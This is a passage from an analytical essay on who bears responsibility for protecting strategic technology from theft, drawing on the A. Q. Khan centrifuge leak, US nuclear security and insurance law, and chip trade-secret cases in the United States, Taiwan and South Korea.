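In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of items that were state secrets. Veerman later told the BVD that a director had wanted the letter, warned that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused to hand it over. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that his warnings had probably contributed to the dismissal. In the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslissing op klacht*, the interior minister expressed regret but found no improper conduct by the state and rejected any liability.

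The government had noticed Khan before Veerman's meeting with the BVD. In 1975 a security official at the economics ministry had him taken off centrifuge work, but a limited inquiry found no reason to go further. Officials also asked the Belgian security service about Khan, without result. Responsibility for vetting was divided between the interior ministry, which carried out the checks, and the economics ministry, which decided when to request them.

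Brinkhorst told the Tweede Kamer that until the early 1970s nobody had seen centrifuges as a proliferation threat. This may explain why FDO could hire Khan in 1972, but by 1976 a ministry had moved him away from the machines and a witness had described his behaviour to the BVD. The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, argued that prosecutors needed hard evidence of a crime, which emerged only when Pakistan's enrichment project became known in 1979. But the Dutch did not need such evidence to warn their partners in Urenco.

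The MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach, according to Hansard (1980), the record of the British parliament. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, answered that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities. She had raised the matter with her Dutch counterpart in December 1979, and he had assured her that everything possible was being done to prevent a repetition (Hansard, 1979). On 18 December, another MP, Ray Whitney, defended Urenco, saying that it had never employed Khan, and blamed the Dutch authorities (Hansard, 1979).

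Urenco did not employ A. Q. Khan, but its secrets were in the office of FDO, the contractor that did, much as F-35 data was later stored on a small firm's server in Adelaide. FDO could have prevented much of the risk at the lowest cost, because it controlled who saw which drawing. But it could not easily have known what Pakistan was trying to buy elsewhere, and it had reason to fear what an investigation might do to its business. A duty to tell the state about suspicious approaches, with protection for the employee who reports them, would have addressed both problems more directly than a fine after the designs had leaked.

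### The quashed conviction and the CIA claim

Dutch prosecutors opened a criminal case against Khan in 1981. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that they issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not extradite him, and that they also began preliminary inquiries into FDO and Van Doorne. An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison for attempted espionage. An appeal court later quashed the conviction, without finding him innocent, because the summons had gone to an address where he no longer lived.

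Donner defended the decision not to try again, arguing that Khan was still in Pakistan, that prosecutors did not know his address, and that a second summons could have failed like the first. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member, objected that Khan had since visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. The criminal file has disappeared, so neither argument can be checked against it. Donner thought officials had probably destroyed it in the 1990s under routine archive rules, but they had kept no record of doing so.

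The claim about the CIA comes from Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister when Khan left and prime minister from 1982. Lubbers suggested in 2005 that the agency had wanted the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn about Pakistan's programme. Donner replied that a full transcript showed Lubbers offering a hypothesis, and that intelligence services did not normally confide in economics ministers. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said the Dutch service knew of no such request. He confirmed that it had discussed the affair with foreign services, but would not say which ones. Van Velzen said that former CIA employees contradicted the ministers.

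Lubbers held senior office at the relevant times, so his account deserves some weight, but no public document supports it. If it is true, the Dutch state chose to let a suspected leak continue to gather intelligence. FDO's carelessness would then account for less of the damage, though the firm still ignored Veerman.

Very few people were held responsible for the loss. Brinkhorst said prosecutors took one company and one individual to court over deliveries to Pakistan, and won one of the two cases. Henk Slebos, a businessman and friend of Khan's, had supplied him for decades. In 2005 a court convicted Slebos of export offences, sentenced him to a year in prison with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000.

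### Enemies of the United States

The Dutch proceedings never settled how much protection a private firm must provide against a foreign state. American law sets a limit on that duty for nuclear reactors, and the limit is clearer than in the rules for any other industry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, defines a design basis threat that every operator must be able to defeat. The published outline includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, automatic weapons, vehicle bombs, help from an insider, and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. At least once every three years, the NRC tests each plant's guards with a mock attack. Operators and their electricity customers pay for the guards and, through licence fees, for most of the NRC's budget, for which it requested $971.5 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according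 to Nuclear News's *NRC news* (2026).

Section 50.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), limits the operator's duty. Under it, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to provide special protection against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule was still in force in December 2025, before a general rewrite of the NRC's rules due by November 2026.

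The rule grew out of a dispute over two reactors that the utility Florida Power & Light applied to build in 1966 at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to consider the risk of a bombing raid from Cuba. He pointed out that the reactors would run until about 2011, so the political situation in 1967 was a poor guide to the danger. The Commission refused to hear the issue and wrote its refusal into a general regulation.

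The Commission gave three reasons. First, a civilian company could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a building to withstand every modern weapon. Second, defence against foreign enemies was traditionally the military's job, which spread its cost across all citizens. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and a public licensing hearing was a bad place to discuss the rest. The Commission added that reactors were like other vital industrial sites in this respect, because an enemy attack on any of them was a risk for the whole nation.

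The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McGowan (1968) reasoned that Congress expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might possess in 1984. The Commission judged that requiring proof against foreign enemies would have prevented a civilian nuclear industry from developing, and the court saw no conflict with what Congress wanted.

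McGowan held only that the Commission had the power to draw this line, not that the law required it. He also listed what Congress meant by "the common defense and security", the phrase Siegel relied on, including keeping privately held nuclear material safe from loss or diversion and denying that material and classified information to disloyal people. An operator therefore had to stop spies from taking classified documents, even though it had no duty to defend against Cuban bombers.

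### The argument after September 2001

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were enemies of the United States, and the 1967 rule covers individuals as well as governments. Read literally, it might have excused operators from preparing for terrorists at all. The NRC instead ordered plants to strengthen their defences in 2002 and 2003. In a 2007 rule, it revised the design basis threat to include attackers whom a private security force could reasonably be expected to defeat, which in practice made an attacker's strength more important than his allegiance.

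The rule left out a deliberate crash by a large airliner. The NRC argued that airport screeners, aviation authorities and the air force were responsible for stopping hijacked aircraft, and that power companies could not run air defences. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian campaign group, had proposed shielding reactors with steel beams and cables, a cheaper, passive measure. Other critics, including Public Citizen and the state of New York, challenged the rule in court, but the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld it in 2009.

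Critics had a stronger case against how the NRC decided what was reasonable. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had removed some weapons from its staff's draft threat after the industry objected. The auditors said this made it appear that the industry's view of what was feasible had counted for more than the evidence about terrorists. A regulator can fairly excuse a company from a task it cannot perform, but someone then has to confirm that the state performs it, because otherwise there may be no soldiers to stop an attacker who is too strong for the guards.

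The NRC later moved part of the burden to reactor designers. Since 2009, applicants with new designs have had to assess the effects of a large aircraft crashing into the plant. They must show that, with little operator action, the reactor core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would remain protected.

### Sabotage and copying

The case for the 1967 line is much weaker when the enemy wants information. A bombing raid has to cross a border or airspace that the state controls, and the military can intercept it or threaten retaliation. Khan entered the Netherlands legally, had a job and used his employer's documents, so no army could have stopped him. The useful precautions, such as limiting who could read which design, were ordinary management decisions inside FDO, and they would have worked equally well against a foreign state's spy and a competitor's.

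Copying is also much harder to notice than an attack. Everyone knows when a reactor has been bombed, but Pakistan's project became public more than three years after Khan left Amsterdam. A damaged plant can be repaired or closed, but the Dutch could not retrieve the designs from Pakistan, let alone from Khan's later customers. A firm that relies on the state to respond after an attack gains little from that response once a rival has a copy.

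The Commission's argument about practicality partly applies here. A company cannot be expected to defeat every method a major intelligence service might use, any more than it can defeat every weapon. Some people have proposed the enemy-of-the-state line for AI companies for this reason. But 50.13 covers attacks and sabotage against a facility, and it does not excuse a licence-holder from guarding classified information, whoever is trying to get it.

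### Insurance, pooled payments and a cap

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private investors were reluctant to build nuclear reactors that might expose them to unlimited claims after an accident. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the act requires operators to insure against harm to the public but caps their liability.

The owners of each large reactor site first buy $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. If claims exceed that sum, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, whichever plant had the accident. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The pool has 95 reactors, including one that has closed. If the money might still fall short, the owners can owe a further 5%, according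 to the NRC.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500m |
| Pooled premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158m each | about $15bn |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, $7.9m per reactor | about $750m |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically; Congress considers further relief | No fixed sum |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, though the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, puts the total at $16.1 billion. Owners pay the pooled premiums in annual instalments, and the NRC adjusts the maximum for inflation every five years.

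The pool gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion because of a mistake at a competitor's plant, so it would benefit from inspections and shared standards even if its own plants were faultless. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Losses above it fall on victims or taxpayers, so an operator does not count them when deciding how much to spend on safety, although it still has reason to avoid losing an expensive plant.

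The Act excludes claims arising from an act of war, so an accident insurer does not have to pay for damage from an invasion. The scheme also requires an identifiable accident and identifiable victims. It covers injury and damage from nuclear material, and copying a stolen centrifuge design causes neither. Any resulting bomb might be built decades later, in another country, with contributions from many other people. Nobody could have used a fund of this kind to make FDO pay for Pakistan's weapons.

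### Research that is secret from the start

American law relies on secrecy to protect nuclear information. Most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document that the government owns or controls, and contractors agree to protect it when they take the work. But under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it, no matter who did the research or paid for it. An engineer who invents a better centrifuge with private money may have created a government secret before any official has seen it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

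The government has rarely tested this power against private work. In 1979 it obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland had based the article on unclassified sources and interviews. Officials dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. No higher court decided whether the rule violates freedom of the press.

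In 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed it privately and wanted to sell it in the United States. The company could continue, but only with cleared staff and controlled sites. Inventors of some nuclear technology must also report it to the US government within 180 days unless they apply for a patent. They cannot patent an invention that is useful only in atomic weapons, though they can ask for compensation.

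Under the born-secret rule, a firm cannot claim that its research was its own business until a government contract arrived. The firm is still responsible for controlling its employees. The photographs Khan requested from Veerman in 1977 would have shown items that were already state secrets.

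## Chip makers: trade-secret suits in America, state-security law in Taiwan and South Korea

A factory makes chips on silicon discs in several hundred steps, each with its own machine, gases, temperature and timing. Anyone can buy a finished chip and examine it under a microscope, but that reveals little about how to make it cheaply and with few defects. Manufacturers spend billions of dollars developing these processes. Most are trade secrets developed without a government contract, so neither the Pentagon's security clause nor the born-secret rule covers them. American law protects them mainly through lawsuits by the owner and criminal prosecution of thieves. Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies depend heavily on chips, treat the loss of certain listed technologies as an offence against the state.

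### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron, based in Idaho, is the largest American maker of memory chips. Its main product is DRAM, the fast memory that holds the data a computer or phone is working on. Micron and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, have long made most of the world's DRAM. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company founded in 2016, wanted to make DRAM but did not know how. It turned to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to develop the technology, although UMC had until then made only logic chips to other companies' designs.

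UMC later admitted that much of the knowledge came from Micron, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. UMC hired Stephen Chen from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, made him a senior vice president and put him in charge of negotiations with Jinhua. Chen recruited two more Micron engineers, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential files. When UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops not connected to the company network, so that staff could read the files without IT noticing. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, the minimum sizes and spacings for the parts of a chip. Taiwanese investigators later searched the offices, and Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua that same month.

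Micron could do nothing about those laptops. UMC had a working security check, but one of its own executives arranged a way around it. Micron had more control earlier. The American indictment alleged that Wang had copied more than 900 files to USB drives and personal cloud storage before he left, which stricter limits on copying might have prevented.

Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in a federal court in California in December 2017. The next month both companies sued Micron for patent infringement in Fujian, Jinhua's home province, and in July 2018 a court there temporarily barred Micron from selling some of its products in China. Any company with large Chinese sales has to consider this kind of retaliation before it reports a theft, so a government that leaves enforcement to the victim may never hear about some leaks.

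In October 2018 the US Commerce Department took a faster route than a lawsuit and put Jinhua on its Entity List. GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* describes this as a list of entities that cannot buy components, software or technology from American firms. Officials can list a company without a trial if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe it threatens national security or foreign policy. The department argued that Jinhua's planned output could drive out American suppliers of chips for military systems. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from Jinhua's new factory, UMC suspended its work on the project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed.

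Days later, prosecutors announced criminal charges against UMC, Jinhua and the three engineers, and valued the stolen secrets at up to $8.75 billion. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It agreed to pay $60 million, the second-largest fine ever in an American criminal trade-secret case, and to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, UMC said, the Justice Department dropped the other charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The fine, which went to the government, was less than 1% of the prosecutors' top valuation.

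Any compensation Micron received came from private settlements. UMC paid Micron an undisclosed sum in November 2021, and Micron and Jinhua settled their dispute in December 2023 on confidential terms. Outsiders cannot tell how much of its loss Micron recovered, or whether UMC paid more than it would have spent developing the technology honestly.

Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua on 27 February 2024 after a trial without a jury. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated the Micron data that had allegedly passed through UMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC's cooperation had not secured a conviction. A company that obtains stolen know-how through a contractor can say that it paid for honest development work. Chen's move to the top of Jinhua makes that harder to believe, but a criminal conviction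 requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The indictment was part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against corporate espionage that had ended by the time of the verdict, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

The Entity List therefore did the most damage to Jinhua, although it was the sanction with the lowest standard of proof. It was the only effective American punishment if Jinhua took part in the theft, but if Jinhua did not, the government crippled an innocent company's factory and owes it no compensation.

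### The reasonable-measures test

To win under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company must show that its information was valuable because others did not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means. It must also show that it took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it and knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. Reverse engineering and independent invention are lawful. A company that wins can recover its losses and the defendant's additional gains, and the court can triple the award if the theft was wilful and malicious.

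Prosecutors must prove that the information meets the same definition of a trade secret. They did so against a former Google engineer, whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice.

American courts have usually applied the test generously. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to record its layout for an unnamed client. A federal appeals court held that du Pont did not need to roof the construction site, because the law does not require an "impenetrable fortress". In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses kept its drawings in a vault but let outside suppliers keep copies. A lower court threw the case out, but Judge Richard Posner revived it on appeal. He reasoned that precautions cost money and slow down work, so an owner need only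 take those whose benefits justify the expense and delay. Like Gordon and Loeb's basic model, this calculation leaves out the harm to outsiders.

Owners sometimes fail the test. In 1983 Minnesota's supreme court rejected a claim by Electro-Craft, a maker of electric motors, which had left sensitive documents unlocked and unmarked and had never made clear to its staff what was secret. Micron avoided a civil ruling on its precautions by settling. UMC's guilty plea implied that at least one Micron file qualified as a trade secret, but it did not resolve whether a company has been careful enough if an engineer can leave with 900 files.

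A careless owner that fails the test loses the right to sue but pays no penalty to the public. Losing that right would be a sensible incentive to protect the technology if the owner were the only victim. But when the technology is strategic, the public also suffers, and the owner's carelessness may prevent the state from prosecuting the thief.

### Taiwan: the National Security Act

Taiwan made trade-secret theft a crime in 2013. A court used that law to fine UMC NT$100 million in 2020 over the Micron affair, but an appeal court later cut the fine to NT$20 million (less than $1 million). In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature amended the National Security Act, adding harsher penalties for stealing secrets about "national core key technologies". These are technologies whose loss to hostile foreign forces would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development.

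The government publishes the list, which had 22 entries in its first version, from December 2023. One covers methods of making chips at 14 nanometres and below, together with the gases, chemicals and equipment they require. The number labels a generation of technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Anyone who steals a listed secret for China, another foreign state or a body controlled by one faces five to 12 years in prison. Stealing one for use abroad carries three to 10 years, even if no government is involved. If an employee commits the crime at work, the court can also fine the employer, unless it did its utmost to prevent the crime.

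The first big case involved a supplier, Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip-making equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was choosing machines for its new 2-nanometre process, and Tokyo Electron wanted to supply the etching machines, which carve patterns into the silicon. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

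From August 2023, Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). From May 2024 to June 2025, a third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unwitting colleague's password to log in to a database he had no right to use, and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of what he found.

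Photographing a screen leaves no copied file for security software to catch. *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC still noticed irregularities, investigated them and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors moved against the suspects less than three weeks later. TSMC acted much more readily than FDO had when Veerman warned it about Khan.

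On 27 April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court issued the first convictions under the 2022 law, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026).

| Defendant | Role | Prosecutors first sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Requested and photographed the files | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Used a colleague's login | – | 6 years |
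| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron employee | Deleted the images | – | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1m |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | NT$120m | NT$150m, suspended on conditions |

The Supreme Court dismissed Chen Li-ming's and Chen Wei-chieh's appeals on 30 July 2026, while Lu's was still pending, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*. Wu, Ko and the prosecutors had accepted the April judgment. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary told Reuters it would not appeal either (Lee (2026), in *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

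The charge against the subsidiary matters most for responsibility. Prosecutors argued that it had not adequately supervised Chen or done enough to prevent the crime, and they found TSMC's secrets still in its cloud storage. The court agreed that the subsidiary had failed to supervise its employees properly, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. The court suspended the fine for three years on condition that the subsidiary pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury.

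Holding the recipient responsible makes economic sense. TSMC could not see what Chen did in his new job, but his managers there could ask how a marketing employee had obtained pictures of a customer's confidential files. The American statute required Micron to prove what UMC knew or should have known, whereas the Taiwanese Act requires a company whose employee has committed the offence to show that it tried hard to prevent it. The Taiwanese requirement gives employers a reason to question new recruits before a theft happens.

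NT$150 million, or about $5 million, was too small a sum to deter a large company. It was some 0.03% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. Losing TSMC's business would have hurt Tokyo Electron far more, but it did not lose it. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the two companies still had a good supply relationship, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026).

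It is unclear how much harm the leak did. According to t.media, TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and its Japanese parent. Tokyo Electron also sells machines to TSMC's competitors, so they could in principle have benefited from better etching equipment, but there is no public evidence that they did. The court seems to have punished the danger of a leak more than any proven damage. That is reasonable for a state, because proof of damage may come years later, as it did with Pakistan's centrifuges, but it is harsh on an engineer who helped a supplier in a friendly country.

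TSMC faced no charge, although an engineer had spent 13 months reading files through someone else's account. The Act sets no security standard for the owners of listed technology. But it uses the ordinary Taiwanese definition of a trade secret, which requires reasonable secrecy measures, so a very careless owner could still undermine a prosecution.

### South Korea: duties for the owner

South Korea regulates the companies that own strategic technology as well as punishing the people who steal it. Its Industrial Technology Protection Act, in force since 2007, lets the industry ministry designate "national core technologies", whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security and the economy. The list has more than 70 entries, from memory chips to shipbuilding. A company that holds one must set up protected areas, control who enters them, have the staff concerned sign confidentiality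 agreements, manage the risk when they leave, and report any leak to the government. The ministry can inspect these arrangements, but the fines for neglecting them are light compared with the prison terms for theft.

Owners cannot freely sell the technology either. If the state helped fund the research, the company needs the ministry's approval to transfer the technology abroad. If the company paid for all of the research, it must notify the ministry in advance, and the ministry can block a transfer that threatens national security. Similar rules apply to foreign takeovers.

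In South Korea, someone who leaks a national core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine from ₩1.5 billion to ₩6.5 billion (about $4.5 million) and the maximum damages for wilful theft from three to five times the loss. They also made it a crime to broker a leak. Prosecutors previously had to prove that an offender's purpose was to have the technology used abroad, but now they need only prove that the offender knew it would be.

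These penalties came too late for the country's most damaging known leak. Samsung spent ₩1.6 trillion (about $1.1 billion) on an 18-nanometre DRAM process and in 2016 became the first company to develop one. That year ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, started up in the Chinese city of Hefei. By 2023 it was mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM, the first Chinese company to do so and the fourth in the world.

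Prosecutors say CXMT planned the theft from the outset. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* describes their account of "Project Hefei", a plan from about August 2016. Under the alleged plan, CXMT would obtain Samsung's recipe by September, hire Samsung's key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. The recipe listed about 620 steps, with the equipment and materials for each.

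*"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) recounts what the trials revealed about how Samsung's process reached Hefei. A Samsung process engineer named Park copied the details by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook in September 2016. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their old salaries after tax, and prosecutors say three later recruits each received ₩1.5 billion to ₩3 billion over four to six years. Even the highest of these packages cost less than 0.2% of what Samsung had spent on the process. Some Koreans joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, and its executives referred to Samsung as "Yellow Mountain".

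Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, calculated the cost of factory equipment. He helped present the Hefei plan to CXMT's executives soon after he joined. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, CXMT's own recipe had 536 steps before the company hired a Korean specialist in ion implantation and 615 afterwards. Jeon told the appeal court that he had only suspected a leak. He also confirmed that CXMT's security rules required staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone arrested or barred from travelling was to send four hearts on WeChat.

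He testified that CXMT's 2018 order for ₩1.5 trillion of equipment had convinced him. It bought all the equipment it needed for its target output at once, and in his view no company would take that risk without a recipe it knew would work.

The authorities found the leak largely by luck. In 2022 they were investigating the theft of a different technology, which involved a former Samsung manager named Kim, who had been CXMT's first head of development. They found a slide file on a server, with photographs of Samsung's recipe. South Korea's export rules had not helped, because they rely on people applying for permission, and people don't do that before carrying a notebook abroad. A bag search at the factory gate might have found the notebook, though an engineer determined to copy 12 pages could probably have got them out another way.

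An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years in prison and a ₩200 million fine. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeal judges had not considered acquiring, using and passing on the secrets as separate acts. Jeon received a seven-year sentence in April 2026, and the Seoul High Court cut it to five years on 22 October. Park is in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest. Most of the other defendants deny knowing that the recipe was stolen.

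Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung ₩5 trillion in sales in 2024 alone. Estimates of the loss to the whole South Korean economy run to tens of trillions of won (유, 2026, *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*). These figures depend on what CXMT would have achieved without Samsung's recipe, which nobody knows. CXMT also had generous state support and licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, so it might have reached mass production anyway, only later. Part of Samsung's loss was also a gain for people who buy memory chips, since another supplier tends to lower prices, a benefit that a leaked bomb design would not bring.

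CXMT now has an estimated 5% to 10% of the world DRAM market, and as far as is publicly known, no South Korean court has made it pay Samsung anything. Jinhua, also founded in 2016, never became a significant producer. Unlike CXMT, it lost access to American equipment before it could start mass production. The two companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison proves little, but cutting off the tools a rival needs may limit the damage from a leak more than imprisoning the people who caused it.

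### Do these laws trap engineers?

Chip engineers have reason to worry about core-technology laws, because the experience that makes them valuable to a new employer usually comes from their previous job. If a company can call ordinary know-how a core technology, its staff may stay in jobs they would rather leave and accept lower pay. Some rules also restrict careers directly. Taiwan's 2022 reforms require people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before travelling to China. South Korean companies with listed strategic technologies can sign agreements that bar designated specialists from joining a foreign competitor for a set period.

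American law gives employees more freedom. An injunction under the Defend Trade Secrets Act cannot forbid someone to take a job, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened theft, not just on what the person knows. California, where much of the chip industry grew up, voids nearly all non-compete clauses.

Defenders of the Asian laws can answer that the criminal offences punish people for taking secrets, and that changing jobs remains legal. That argument depends on whether courts can tell a secret from an engineer's experience. Several CXMT defendants say the Korean staff rebuilt the process by pooling their memories. At his first trial Jeon agreed that this was possible, but on appeal he said it was not. He was hoping for a shorter sentence by then, so his reversal is weak evidence. Park's notes and Kim's photographs are much better evidence, because engineers who could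 remember 600 steps would not have needed them.

Jeon's position is harder to judge. He said he had worked only with older processes, down to 40 nanometres, and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one. The trial court convicted him because it found that he had joined the scheme and had used the technology knowing it came from Samsung. The conviction seems fair for someone who helped present the plan to the company's executives. It would be less fair to convict a junior recruit who only wondered why the recipe had improved so quickly. The distinction between knowing and suspecting is more important now that the 2025 amendments have lowered the standard of intent.

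### Are the sentences too light?

Many South Koreans think that courts let industrial spies off lightly. 유 contrasts a prison term of six years and four months with losses in the tens of trillions of won, and reports that 90% of the public want tougher punishment. In another case, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, examined 33 first-instance judgments under the Industrial Technology Protection Act in 2021. Courts acquitted the defendants in 20 and suspended the sentences in nine.

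The acquittals suggest that prosecutors struggled to prove their cases, which is a different problem from leniency. Part of the difficulty comes from relying on lists of protected technologies. 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) reports that the judges in the SK Hynix case applied the rules at the time of the offence to decide whether a technique for bonding chips counted as a protected advanced technology. Officials therefore have to list a technology before someone steals it, which is difficult in an industry that changes every year.

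Punishments have also become heavier. South Korea's sentencing commission raised the recommended maximum sentence for leaking a national core technology abroad to 18 years in 2024. In June 2026 an appeal court upheld the prison sentence of a researcher who had passed wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company after missing a promotion, and it increased his accomplices' terms, according to 서울신문's *승진 탈락하자 반도체 핵심기술 중국에 넘긴 연구원 항소심서 ‘실형’* (2026).

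Shorter sentences can also encourage defendants to give evidence, which improves investigators' chances of finding the people who organised a theft. The Seoul High Court took two years off Jeon's term partly because he was testifying in other CXMT cases, where most defendants admit nothing. Chen Li-ming, whom Taiwanese prosecutors credited with identifying Chen Wei-chieh, also received a shorter sentence.

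Longer prison terms probably deter less than their supporters hope. CXMT's alleged theft stayed hidden for about six years, and Park has avoided prison by staying in China. An engineer who expects to earn several times his salary and never be caught will not care much whether the maximum sentence is 15 years or 18. Raising the chance of detection would deter him more, but detection depends largely on his employer.

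### What the robbed company must do

The three systems place different demands on that company.

| | United States | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security standard? | Courts, after a theft | Courts, after a theft | The industry ministry, in advance |
| Who pays for protection? | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Who checks it? | The other side's lawyers, if there is a case | The defence, if there is a case | The ministry, which can inspect |
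| Who answers for a loss? | The thief and the company that used the secret | The thief and an employer that failed to prevent the crime | Mainly the individual thief |

An American owner has the most freedom to choose its precautions, but also the most work to do after a theft. Micron chose its own precautions, discovered what had happened, paid its own lawyers and put up with retaliation in China. A small company might have given up. In Taiwan, TSMC mainly contributed by detecting the leak and reporting it quickly, and the state then did the expensive work. TSMC still influenced the outcome, as the court gave Chen Wei-chieh a longer term than the other TSMC engineers partly because the company had not forgiven him.

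South Korean owners have duties whether or not anyone steals from them, but the state can prosecute a thief even if the owner was careless. South Korea's Supreme Court has held that the Act protects an industrial technology even if it does not meet the tests for a trade secret, which include the owner's efforts to keep it secret. A thief therefore cannot benefit from the owner's poor security, as one can in America. Owners also have one less reason to invest in security, so the incentive has to come from the ministry's inspections, and there is little public evidence of how strict those are.

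None of the three countries requires a chip maker to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The usual precautions, such as access limits, secrecy agreements and exit checks, correspond roughly to the insider protections at RAND's SL3. They may be adequate against a competitor that recruits insiders, which is how both Jinhua and CXMT are said to have obtained their technology.

The Seoul court that first sentenced Jeon considered whether Samsung bore some of the blame. It doubted that the company had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets and counted this in Jeon's favour, 채 reports. Better pay for the few engineers who know a whole recipe would cost little compared with ₩1.6 trillion of research. But the court could act on its doubt only by shortening Jeon's sentence, not by penalising Samsung.

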